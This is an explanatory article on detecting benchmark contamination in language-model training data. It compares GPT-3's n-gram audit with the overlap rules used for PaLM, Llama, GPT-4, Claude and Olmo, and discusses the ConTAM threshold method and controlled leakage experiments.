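| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a Wikipedia passage | 13 | 94% | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage that need counting or sums | 13 | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Symbol insertion | Recovering a word with symbols between its letters | 7 | 86% | 66.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Winograd | Deciding what a pronoun refers to | 9 | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
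| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word of a passage | 13 | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA | Choosing the better way to do a practical task | 8 | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| WMT16 | Translating German news into English | 12 | 25% | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| Anagrams 2 | Unscrambling a word | 2 | 7% | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest ending | 13 | 2% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |

### Flags without leaked answers

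QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP give the model a passage and ask questions about it. The audit counted the passage as part of each item, so a copy of one Wikipedia article in the training data could flag every question about that article. In every match that Brown and colleagues inspected by hand, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions or answers.

A model gains little from having read the passage before, and much less than it would from knowing the answers, because the test supplies the passage anyway. There may still be some gain, since the small GPT-2 models that Jiang and colleagues trained did slightly better on SQuAD after seeing only its text.

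If many items are flagged but removing them doesn't change the score, most of the flags may be false positives. When a flag is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer, the flagged items are much like the others, so removing them doesn't change the average. SQuAD 2.0 fits this pattern, since GPT-3 scored 69.9 on flagged items and 68.4 on clean ones.

Later audits have found the same pattern. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that SQuAD overlapped heavily with the training data but showed no gain in score. The model in *DataComp-LM* (2024) did slightly better on the less contaminated items of SQuAD and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which uses GPT-3's 13-word protocol, attributes the matches it found in BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU to source passages rather than leaked answers.

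Symbol insertion produced false positives for a different reason. The model has to remove stray symbols from a string such as "b.a!k/e!r.y", but the audit's normalisation step also removed them. The audit therefore compared the solved puzzle with the training data and matched ordinary text.

On the German-to-English translation test, the flagged items scored 6.6 points higher than the clean ones. Brown and colleagues inspected the flagged items and found no German sentence paired with its English translation, only snippets of news in one language or the other. They treated these matches as harmless. But an English snippet is part of the expected translation, so a model that has seen it may be more likely to produce that wording.

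A score that barely changes on clean data does not always mean that the flagged overlaps were false positives. Many LAMBADA passages appeared to be in the training data, but GPT-3 seems to have gained little from them, as its clean score was only 0.4 points below its overall score. OpenAI had also presented the task in a fill-in-the-blank format, which prevented the model from simply continuing a memorised passage.

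### PIQA and Winograd

Brown and colleagues marked the PIQA and Winograd scores with an asterisk to warn of possible contamination, though the evidence was quite different in the two cases.

On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the 526 flagged items and 79.3% on the other 1,312. With that many items, the 10.6-point gap can't plausibly be due to chance. But OpenAI had assembled its training data before PIQA's test set came out, and the test answers were not public. The overlap came from web pages that crowdworkers had used as sources when writing PIQA.

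Brown and colleagues suspected that the items copied from those pages were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. They admitted that they could not prove this. The comparison now looks weaker than it did in 2020, because the smaller model had about 7 billion parameters and Wei and colleagues have since measured gains from leaked items in models of 8 billion or fewer.

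A source page can also contain the answer along with the question. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applies GPT-3's audit to FLAN, a Google model with its own training data. In 93 of 1,838 PIQA items, both the goal and the solution overlapped with that data. FLAN's PIQA score fell by more than 1% on the clean subset, and Meta estimated a large gain from contamination on PIQA for Llama 3. These results do not establish that contamination raised the scores, because the overlapping items may be easier for every model.

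A typical Winograd item is a sentence such as "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too big", and the model has to decide what "it" refers to. Inspection found 132 of the 273 items in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the test. Radford and colleagues had found 8-word matches for only ten items in GPT-2's training data. The main text of the GPT-3 paper gives the share of flagged items as 45%, but its results table lists 164 flagged items, or 60%. The higher figure is more credible because the 132 confirmed items already make up 48% of the test.

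The effect of these leaked items on the Winograd score is much less certain. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on the flagged items and 86.2% on the clean ones, but with so few items, chance alone would often produce a four-point gap.

### Clean subsets that are easier or harder

The audit's comparison isolates the effect of contamination only if the flagged and clean items are equally difficult. Let f be the share of items that the audit flags. Let b be the number of points that contamination adds to the model's score on those items, and d the number of points by which the model would have done better on them anyway. Then

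score on all items − score on clean items = f(d + b).

The inflation in the overall score is fb, but the audit gives only the sum of d and b, not b itself. For PIQA, f is 0.29 and d + b is 10.6, which gives the observed difference of three points. All three points are inflation if the flagged items are no easier than the rest, but none are if the flagged items are 10.6 points easier.

A difference in difficulty can also hide contamination. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's items leaked, and without the leak a model would score 50% on those and 60% on the others. If the leak raises its score on the first group to 60%, the two scores match and the audit detects no effect. But the model would have scored 56% overall without the leak, so its published score of 60% is four points too high.

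GPT-3's results show that flagged and clean items can differ in ways unrelated to contamination. In the anagram tasks, many of the flagged items were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak", where the scrambled word is already the answer. GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the flagged items in one of these tasks and 37.4% of the rest. Removing the trivial items made the test harder, which lowered the score without any contamination. The clean score for DROP was seven points lower than the overall score, even though inspection had found no leaked questions. Brown and colleagues concluded that the few remaining items probably came from a slightly different distribution.

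They acknowledged that the clean subset might be easier, which could cancel out the effect of memorisation on the flagged items, but they thought this unlikely. On many benchmarks, removing the flagged items barely changed the score, and the pattern was similar in smaller models, which should memorise less. The small changes are persuasive evidence against a large hidden effect across all the benchmarks, because the two effects would have to cancel out again and again. But some of those changes are uninformative. In 16 of the 42 sets of results, the audit flagged less than 10% of the items, and removing so few barely changes the overall score even if their scores are very different from the rest. On HellaSwag, the flagged items scored seven points higher than the clean ones, but removing them changed the overall score by only 0.1 points because there were so few.

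Auditors also cannot correct for d by assuming that it always has the same sign. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and circulate them less widely. If so, audits would tend to overstate inflation. But on RACE-m, a set of English exam questions for middle-school pupils, GPT-3 scored 53.0% on flagged items and 60.4% on clean ones, so the flagged items there seem to have been harder.

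Even controlled experiments can have this problem if they compare different questions. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted groups of benchmark questions into pretraining data, repeating each group a different number of times. After further training, the effect was still significant for the groups with the most and the fewest copies, but not for those in between. The researchers suspected the groups had differed from the start.

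Testing the same items with and without exposure removes d. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) did this with 2,048 artificial database and programming tasks whose answers a model could not work out from the question. For each type of task, he fine-tuned two copies of a model and gave each copy the answers to a different half, so every task had one copy that had seen its answer and one that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. These figures do not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, where a model can often reach the answer by reasoning, but the design guarantees that easier items did not cause the gain. OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-3 to apply this design to its pretraining data.

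### Matches that the audit missed

Brown and colleagues thought it likely that either the audit had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, propose a third explanation, that the audit missed many contaminated items. As in the earlier example of the 1,000-item test, leaked items left in the clean subset raise its score, which makes the effect of contamination look smaller.

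Singh and colleagues ran overlap checks with several match lengths on seven other models. On nearly every benchmark, checks that required matches longer than eight tokens missed items on which the models did unusually well. For one of the models on PIQA, an 8-token check found some overlap in 68% of the items, and a 10-token check found it in only 34%. GPT-3's audit counted words, which are often longer than tokens, so even its minimum match of eight words was stricter than an eight-token match. Singh and colleagues conclude that the audit's matching was probably too strict, which may explain why contamination seemed to matter so little.

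Their evidence has the same weakness as GPT-3's because they also compare scores on different items, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are only correlational. A shorter match might pick out more leaked items or more easy ones.

GPT-3's audit could have flagged too much on some benchmarks and too little on others. A long Wikipedia passage can easily contain a 13-word match even if no question about it has leaked. The same rule can miss a short problem that was copied with a small edit. If someone copies the bakery problem but writes "apiece" instead of "each", none of its six 13-word runs will match, while an 8-word check would still find matches on both sides of the change.

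## Why does the same test item pass one threshold and fail another?

The bakery problem with "apiece" in place of "each" can count as contaminated at one match length and not at another, and match length is only one of the settings a developer has to choose. Two developers can therefore search the same data for the same question, both call their method n-gram overlap, and reach opposite conclusions.

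### The settings of an overlap check

A check can measure a match in words, tokens or characters. OpenAI used words for GPT-3 but switched to characters for GPT-4. It removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character substrings from each test item, and flagged the item if any appeared in the training data (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). At an average of five letters per word, 50 characters is ten words. Meta and Anthropic count tokens, which are often shorter than words, so a match of eight tokens may cover only five or six words.

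Normalisation removes differences that the developer considers irrelevant. GPT-3's audit ignored capitals and punctuation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* follows the same 13-word protocol but keeps capitals, so a question reprinted in capitals would match under the first rule but not the second. *TinyGSM* (2023), which introduces 11 million school-maths questions written by GPT-3.5, also removes numbers. If all three numbers in the bakery problem change, the new version shares no run longer than six words with the original, but the two are identical once the numbers are removed.

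Some checks allow small differences inside a match. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on that model, requires a shared run to be longer than ten tokens and allows up to four of them to differ, but not the last one or any of the first ten. This helps more with long items than with short ones. If each word of the bakery problem is one token, replacing the ninth of 18 with "apiece" leaves unchanged runs of eight and nine, both too short to start a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool for very large text collections, is less strict and accepts a ten-token run if the training data contains a sufficiently similar one.

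The flagging threshold determines how much of a test item has to match the training data. GPT-3's audit and GPT-4's check flag an item after a single match. Other checks calculate the share of the item that matches, but they do not all calculate it the same way. Google's rule for its PaLM model, as *Llama 2* describes it, treats an item as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams occur in the training data. Meta counts a token as contaminated if it lies inside a matching run, and an item's score is the percentage of its tokens that are contaminated.

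A developer also has to choose whether to measure the matching share of the test item or of the training document. Suppose a 2,000-word web page contains a complete copy of a 40-word question. All 28 of the question's 13-grams match, but they make up only 1.4% of the page's 1,988. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes an index for searching trillions of tokens, discards a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the test data. That rule would keep this page. It suits the paper's test sets, which consist of whole documents, but it is a poor way to find quoted questions.

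Published descriptions do not always make clear which share the developer measured. *Llama 2* and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) treat PaLM's 70% as a share of the test item. Jiang and colleagues took it as a share of the n-grams in a sentence of a training document, and found that very few documents qualified. On a news-summary benchmark, their version of the PaLM rule, with 8-grams and a 70% threshold, flagged 0.03% of the training data. Their version of the Llama 2 rule flagged 14.7% at the same threshold, although its match length was longer, at 14.

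In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the filter for longer test items drops training documents "with more than a 40% 20-gram overlap with any evaluation". This could mean 40% of the document's 20-grams or 40% of the evaluation's. For multiple-choice tests, Anthropic drops documents that contain at least five exact question-answer pairs, so a page with four would pass that filter.

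### Rules that developers have published

Recent reports add more variations. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), another search tool, applies Llama 2's cut-offs to 50-character substrings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that flags a test item if more than half of its tokens match. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from any matching n-gram, extends the match in both directions and counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match. The Olmo developers tuned the cut-off by reading results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, uses a modified version of Olmo 3's tool. It raises the match length for questions from the default of five tokens to eight, gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short items.

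| Date | Model or tool | Use | Match length | What it flags | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Audit | 8 to 13 words, set for each benchmark | Items with one match | Brown and colleagues |
| 2022 | PaLM | Audit | 8-grams | Items with at least 70% of their 8-grams in the training data | *Llama 2*, describing PaLM |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Audit | 50 characters, without spaces or symbols | Items with a match for any of three random substrings | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
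| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Audit | Over 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches | Clean below 20% of the item's tokens, "dirty" from 80% | *Llama 2* |
| January 2024 | Infini-gram | Filter | 13-grams | Documents with at least 80% of their 13-grams in the test data | *Infini-gram* |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Audit | 8 tokens | Items above a share of tokens set for each benchmark | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
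| June 2025 | Infini-gram mini | Audit | 50 characters | Clean below 20% of the item's substrings, "dirty" from 80% | *Infini-gram mini* |
| August 2025 | Foundation AI security model | Audit and filter | 8-grams | Items with over 50% of their tokens in a match | *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Filter | 20 tokens | Documents with over 40% overlap | Anthropic |
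| December 2025 | Olmo 3 | Filter | n-grams sampled at intervals, then extended | Documents with enough adjacent matches | *Olmo 3* |
| February 2026 | SoftMatcha 2 | Audit | 10 tokens, with a similarity of at least 0.6 | Items with at least 80% of their 10-token runs matched | *SoftMatcha 2* |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon | Filter | 8 tokens for questions, then extended | Documents with a weighted score of at least 0.85 | *K2-Horizon* |

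### One question under seven rules

Suppose a 40-word question shares two separate runs of words with a web page, one of 12 words and one of 9, and matches nothing else in the training data. Suppose also that each word is one token of five letters, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and that the runs are too far apart for a tolerance of four mismatches to join them.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
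|---|---|---|
| One 13-word match | The longest run has 12 words | Clean |
| One 8-word match | Both runs are long enough | Contaminated |
| 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | 5 + 2 = 7 of 33, or 21% | Clean |
| Runs of over 10 tokens, cut-offs at 20% and 80% (Llama 2) | 12 of 40 tokens, or 30% | Between the cut-offs |
| Over half of tokens in 8-gram matches (Foundation AI) | 12 + 9 = 21 of 40, or 52.5% | Contaminated |
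| Over 40% of 20-grams (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0 of 21 | Clean |
| Three random 50-character substrings (GPT-4) | 11 of the 151 possible substrings match | Contaminated about one time in five |

In GPT-3's audit, OpenAI set the match length by the shorter items in each benchmark, so the same question would pass in a benchmark of long questions and fail in a benchmark of short ones. GPT-4's check could give different results if OpenAI ran it twice on the same question, because it uses three randomly chosen substrings.

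The PaLM and Foundation AI rules both look for 8-grams, but the overlap is 21% under the rule that counts matching 8-grams and 52.5% under the rule that counts the words they cover. A shared run of r words contains only r − n + 1 n-grams, so a run of nine words adds nine matching words but only two matching 8-grams. The gap is widest when the overlap consists of many short runs, and it almost disappears when one long run covers most of the item.

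These results don't establish whether the question leaked, so someone has to read the matching text. The page may be an edited copy if the 21 shared words include the names and numbers that make the question distinctive, but it may be unrelated to the benchmark if they are standard instructions.

Real benchmarks show similar disagreements. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending, GPT-3's audit flagged 2% of the items. In the Llama 2 audit, with a minimum run of 40 tokens, 26% of the items reached the 20% cut-off and 8% reached the 80% cut-off. For Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a contaminated share of 85%. The three models had different training data, which must explain part of the variation. But the two Llama 2 figures come from the same data and matches, so the threshold alone accounts for the threefold difference between them.

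### Changing every thirteenth word

A single-match rule using 13-grams can miss a nearly verbatim copy. If someone copies a long text but changes every 13th word, each unchanged stretch has only 12 words, so the copy shares no 13-gram with the original even though about 92% of the words are the same. In the 40-word question, this means changing words 13, 26 and 39. At least three changes are needed because the first 39 words contain three separate runs of 13, and each needs a change.

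If every nth word in a copy of a test item is changed, the copy shares no n-gram with the original but keeps (n − 1)/n of its words. At a match length of n = 8, the copy can therefore keep 87.5% of its words without a match.

A rule that requires a certain share of n-grams can miss copies with even fewer changes. If someone changes one word in every k, then k − n of every k n-grams survive in a long text. The surviving share is (k − n)/k, which falls below a flagging threshold t when

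k < n / (1 − t).

PaLM's rule uses 8-grams and a 70% threshold, so a copy needs only one word changed in every 26 to count as clean. That leaves 69% of the 8-grams intact, just below the threshold, and 96% of the words in place. Claude Opus 4.5's rule uses 20-grams and a 40% threshold, so a copy needs only one token changed in every 33 to get through the filter. That leaves 39% of the 20-grams and 97% of the original tokens.

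GPT-3's single-match rule would catch both of these copies, because their unchanged stretches of 25 words and 32 tokens contain many runs of 13. A shorter match length therefore does not make a rule stricter if the flagging threshold rises with it. PaLM's rule looks for shorter matches than GPT-3's, but it can miss a copy with half as many changes as it would take to evade GPT-3's rule.

Scattered changes affect rules that count tokens much less than rules that count n-grams. If every 13th word is different, only five of every thirteen 8-grams still match (38%), but those 8-grams cover 92% of the words. Llama 2's rule also gives 92%, even without its tolerance for mismatches, because each unchanged 12-word stretch is longer than ten tokens. A copy escapes such a rule only if the changes break up most of the long matching runs.

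### Stock phrases and famous quotations

Requiring a shorter n-gram match catches more edited copies, but also more coincidences. Of the 11 million synthetic questions in *TinyGSM*, 22 shared a 13-gram with the test set of GSM8K, the school-maths benchmark, while about 38,000 (0.35%) shared an 8-gram. Some of the additional matches may be partial copies, since GPT-3.5, which generated the questions, could have seen the test set in training. But school-maths problems reuse a few sentence patterns, especially once the numbers are removed, so many of the matches are probably stock phrasing.

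A very short match is almost no evidence of contamination. *Latxa* (2024), which introduces a language model for Basque, notes that runs of one to five words tend to be common word combinations. Because its test items vary so much in length, the paper reports how many matched at several match lengths instead of setting just one. Questions in one of its benchmarks, a Basque proficiency test, have a median length of four words. Even a complete match with a question that short may be a coincidence, and an 8-word rule cannot apply to it.

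Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem because many begin the same way. "Which of the following is the best example of" has nine words, enough for two 8-grams, and it appears in quizzes on many subjects. In the Llama 3 audit, 8-token matches flagged so much of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, that Meta could not usefully estimate the performance gain, even with higher flagging thresholds. Meta suggests that these benchmarks may need other detection methods.

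A longer match length removes most stock phrases but not famous quotations. "We hold these truths to be self-evident, that all men are created equal" has 13 words, so a history question that quotes it would fail GPT-3's audit because the quotation appears on many pages unrelated to the benchmark. GPT-3's filter avoided this by ignoring phrases found in more than ten documents, at the risk of missing a widely copied test question. *K2-Horizon* reduces the weight of common n-grams, which carries a similar risk.

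Long items can also accumulate matches from unrelated pages. An item might reach 80% contamination even though no single page contains more than one of its sentences. The model then probably never saw the whole item. To reduce this effect, Meta repeated the Llama 2 audit with minimum runs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Singh and colleagues propose counting only the tokens in the longest matching run. With 8-token matches, the 40-word question would then score 30% instead of 52.5%.

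Allowing mismatches also causes false alarms. One question in the MATH benchmark begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11". Using tolerant matching, *SoftMatcha 2* found training text that follows the same template, which it classes separately from a reworded copy of the question. Many textbooks contain the same kind of problem with different numbers. Whether the match is an error depends on the definition of contamination, as with the 19-tray bakery problem. An exact check would not have flagged this question, but it would also have missed the reworded copies that tolerant matching finds.

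### Corpus size, computing cost and lost documents

Chance matches become more common as training sets grow. A phrase that occurs once in every 100 billion tokens is probably absent from a corpus of 10 billion, but it should appear about 150 times in the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on. A match length that caused few false positives on an older corpus can therefore cause many on a current one. Larger corpora also contain more real copies, so a developer cannot solve the problem just by requiring longer matches.

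Limited computing power restricts how thoroughly a developer can search. Meta's search for Llama 2 covered 2 trillion tokens in about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores, or roughly 10,500 core-hours. It takes less computation to index the benchmarks, which are small, and pass the training data through that index, as *K2-Horizon* does. *Olmo 3* also saves work by checking n-grams only at regular intervals, so it can miss a short match. If a check tests every fourth 8-gram, for example, only a shared run of at least 11 words is certain to contain one that it tests.

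The Olmo developers also concentrated on midtraining, a later stage with less data, citing evidence that memorisation is strongest near the end of training. This greatly reduces the searching required, but Kocyigit and Yildirim found that an advantage from early leaks can fade during pretraining and return after post-training. Other researchers search for only part of each benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* samples 1,000 items from large test sets, and *SoftMatcha 2* samples 400. These samples are enough to estimate how much of a benchmark leaked, but not to identify every leaked item or build a complete clean subset.

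Developers also worry about losing useful training text, but published filters have removed little. *Infini-gram* removed 0.08% of the 931 million documents in one public corpus, with the highest loss, 2%, among files from the code-sharing site GitHub. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* removed every document that shared even one 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, which was 0.13% of a corpus of 630 million documents. It then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on selections from the remaining data, and their average accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within the normal variation between training runs.

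These results suggest that a filter for long matches can tolerate many false positives. Short test items are more difficult, because their wording may occur in many unrelated documents. Wei and colleagues needed to know exactly how often their models had seen each inserted text, so they adjusted the match length to the length of the text. For texts of more than 40 tokens, they searched for runs half as long as the text. They decided that removing every document that matched a short test item might discard too much data, so they dropped the short items instead. This is possible in an experiment, but not for a developer who wants to report a score on a standard benchmark.

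Another way to limit the loss is to filter for fewer benchmarks. The K2-Horizon developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. In the data for which they give full figures, this removed 88,625 documents, and no dataset lost more than 0.026%. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches were nearly exact, scoring 0.95 or higher, so a cut-off somewhat above 0.85 would have removed much the same material. The other 190 benchmarks are a larger uncertainty, because someone who tests a K2-Horizon model on one of them cannot assume that the filter removed its matches.

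A dataset may be released without the decontamination filter described in its paper. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of web text translated into 36 languages and a filter that flagged 34,969 of the English source documents. The developers used the filter for a controlled training experiment but released the full collection without decontamination.

A false positive in a filter removes only some ordinary text, but an audit that flags too much may give no usable estimate, as happened with Llama 3 on MMLU. This is a reason to use a stricter matching rule in an audit than in a filter. Meta did the opposite for Llama 3. Its audit of the pretraining data counted eight-token overlaps as matches, but its filter for post-training data removed only exact matches with benchmark prompts. The audit would flag the version of the bakery problem with "apiece", while the filter would leave it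 in the post-training data.

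## Which threshold best predicts an inflated score?

One way to choose between overlap rules is to check whether the model scores higher on the items each rule flags than on the rest, as it should if the flagged items are contaminated. In November 2024, Singh and colleagues introduced a procedure based on this idea, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). It rates each rule and threshold by the resulting estimate of performance gain.

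### Estimated gain and the z-score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and an audit flags 600 of them. A model solves 80% of the flagged items (480) and 50% of the other 400 (200), so it scores 68% overall. The estimated performance gain is the overall score minus the score on the unflagged items, or 68 − 50 = 18 points. This is smaller than the 30-point gap between the two groups because only 60% of the items are flagged, and 60% of 30 is 18.

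An auditor who simply picked the threshold with the largest gain could be misled by chance. Suppose a looser threshold flags 990 items, and the model solves four of the ten that remain. The estimated gain is now 28 points, but one more correct answer among those ten would cut it to about 18. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the gain by a standard error, which measures how much the clean score would vary by chance:

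z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

N is the number of items in the clean subset, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's marks on the whole benchmark. If each answer is marked right or wrong and the model scores 68%, σ is √(0.68 × 0.32), or about 47 points. The standard error is then 2.3 points with 400 clean items and 14.8 points with ten, which gives z values of 7.7 and 1.9, so the method selects the threshold that flags 600 items. If two thresholds give the same gain, it selects the one that flags fewer items, because a larger clean subset has a smaller standard error.

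*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) replaces the formula with a simulation, comparing the clean score with the scores after removing items at random. On two of its three tests, the clean scores were within the normal range for random removal. On the third, one mix of training data gave a clean score too low to be explained by chance (p < 0.01). But both calculations rule out only chance, so a clean score could still be low because the flagged items were easier than the clean ones.

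### Four measures on 13 benchmarks

Singh and colleagues tested seven Llama 1 (7 to 65 billion parameters) and Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion) models because they could search the pretraining data of both families. They used four overlap measures, which each score a test item between 0 and 1. Three follow rules that developers had already published, and the fourth, longest match, is new. The table shows how each measure scores the earlier 40-word question, which shares one run of 12 words and one of 9 with a web page, and the results for all 91 combinations of model and benchmark.

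| Measure | Score for an item | 40-word question | Combinations with a significant gain | Average z in those combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | Share of its n-grams in the training data | 21% | 37 | 6.8 |
| Token match | Share of its tokens inside any match | 52.5% | 36 | 6.9 |
| Token extend | The same, but a match may continue past a few mismatches | 52.5% | 33 | 7.7 |
| Longest match | Share of its tokens inside the longest match | 30% | 54 | 6.3 |

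For each measure, Singh and colleagues calculated the estimated gain at every threshold and plotted it against the share of items flagged. Lowering the threshold removes items from the clean subset. The gain rises if the model did better on the removed items than on those that remain. The researchers counted the new flags as true positives if the gain rose and as false positives if it fell.

Longest match was the only measure that found significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. Maths problems contain many stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of", and the other measures add up matches of this kind from unrelated pages. Longest match has the lowest average z-score in the table largely because its average includes these benchmarks, where the effect was weaker and the other measures found no significant gains.

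It did worse than the others on HellaSwag and, to a lesser degree, PIQA. On these tests, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so any phrase seen in training may help if it appears in the correct option, even if it came from an unrelated page. Singh and colleagues doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

Match lengths of 10, 13 and 20 tokens missed items that an 8-token match caught. For the largest Llama model on PIQA, the gain estimated by n-gram overlap was never above about 4 points with the longer matches, but was at least 10 points with the best 8-token rule. The study tested no match shorter than 8 tokens, so a shorter one might have done better.

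Counting only runs of tokens that appeared at least five times in the training data missed some items with an apparent gain, because the text they matched occurred there only once. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it barely changed which items ranked as most contaminated. This tolerance covers only substitutions, so an inserted word would still break a match.

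### Why the best threshold varied

The best thresholds were far below the 70% or 80% that some developers use. For the Llama models, the best longest-match thresholds were about 5% on BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks), 8% on MBPP, 10% to 12% on GSM8K and about 20% on MATH. The highest threshold was 40%, on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, where token match worked better.

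The best threshold varies between benchmarks partly because a threshold is a share of the item, and items differ in length. An eight-token match is 10% of an 80-token problem but 2% of a 400-token one. Benchmarks also differ in how much stock phrasing they contain, and the threshold has to be high enough that stock phrasing alone doesn't flag an item.

The best threshold also depends on the model. On GSM8K, the larger Llama models seemed to benefit from weaker matches. One problem about toy cars and motorcycles had a contamination score of only 0.115, because its longest match was the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles", in a passage with a different number of cars. Only the two larger models solved it, though Singh and colleagues caution that a single item proves little. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the smaller Llama models gained more from contamination, perhaps because the larger ones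 already did well without it.

The best threshold for a given benchmark varied little between models, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with 0.1 between benchmarks. An auditor who has to reuse a threshold from another audit should therefore choose an audit of the same benchmark, even if it tested a different model.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies the estimated gain to MMLU, flagging a question only if a web page contains the correct answer as well as at least 30% of the question's 8-grams. The answer requirement excludes pages that merely share a source passage with the question, but a matching page may not have been in the training data.

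### Large gains and missing gains

Llama 65B gained an estimated 18 points from contamination on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The largest Pythia model gained roughly 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules flagged the wrong items.

The two largest estimated gains are uncertain for different reasons. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and its average z-score with longest match was 2.6, so its estimated gain is imprecise. BIG-Bench Hard's average was 12.1, which rules out chance. But that benchmark combines 23 tasks of varying difficulty, and a 5% match may be only a phrase that many items in one task share. If the easier tasks happened to use more common phrases, their items would be flagged more often, and the estimated gain would be high even without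 a leak.

On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the measures flagged up to about half of the items, but there was no significant gain. Singh and colleagues treat those flags as false positives. The COPA result is weak evidence for this because the test has only 100 items. If an audit flags half of them and the model scores 80% overall, the standard error is 5.7 points, so even a 10-point gain would not be significant. The SIQA result is more informative because that test is much larger.

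Equal averages can also hide effects on individual questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods for undoing contamination. If a model becomes more likely to solve half of the questions and equally less likely to solve the other half, its average stays the same even though its chance of solving every question has changed. The estimated gain is also a difference between averages, so it can hide such effects too, and leaks can lower scores. When Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a pronoun test, in one format and tested them in another, their models did worse on those items than on unseen ones.

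### Choosing a threshold by its effect

ConTAM picks the threshold with the clearest effect and reports that effect as the estimated gain. With one threshold chosen in advance, a z-score above 2 would occur by chance about one time in 40. Choosing among many thresholds, measures and settings makes such a score much more likely. This hardly matters for a z-score of 12, but it could matter for MBPP, whose average was 2.3. Singh and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve as well as its highest point. An auditor could also choose the threshold on half of the items and measure the gain on the other half.

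They defend using scores to judge a rule by arguing that contamination with no effect on scores matters little to someone interpreting a benchmark. They accept that this method cannot show that real contamination was harmless, because it counts harmless contamination as a false positive. The method also fails when a rule flags nearly all or almost none of a benchmark, because there are then too few unflagged or flagged items to compare.

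A more serious problem is that the flagged items may simply be easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that searching through enough rules could favour one that picks out easy questions. They reply that auditors should compare only measures that plausibly detect contamination, and that a rule for finding easy items would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. The second reply is not fully convincing, because if people quote easy questions more often in every subject, an overlap measure would pick out easy items on many benchmarks.

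These comparisons are only correlational. A direct test would have to remove the matching text and retrain the model, which is very expensive for a large one. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) did this for a much smaller model that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. On BLEU, which measures phrase overlap with a reference translation, the model scored 47.3 on all 50 test sentences and 39.6 on the clean ones, an estimated gain of 7.7 points from contamination. After retraining without the documents that the test sentences came from, it scored 45.2 overall and 40.3 on the clean sentences.

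Removing the documents lowered the overall score by only 2.1 points, leaving an estimated gain of 4.9. Medical instructions and offering formulae recur across thousands of inscriptions, so the flagged sentences were probably easy to translate even without their source documents. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 sentences, and some identical phrases may have remained in other documents. Still, the result is direct evidence that an estimated gain can be several times the effect of the leak.

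### Inserting test items on purpose

Experimenters can avoid the problem of easy items by choosing at random which items leak, or by training a second model without the leaked items. The experiments below inserted complete items, so they can show how much a leak inflates scores but not how much partial overlap is needed to inflate them.

In a January 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues added all of SQuAD's test questions and answers to the training data of a small GPT-2 model, then sorted the items with a version of Llama 2's rule. The model scored 10.2 on the "dirty" items and 11.4 on the rest, so the audit did not reveal the leak, even though the leak had raised the model's overall score.

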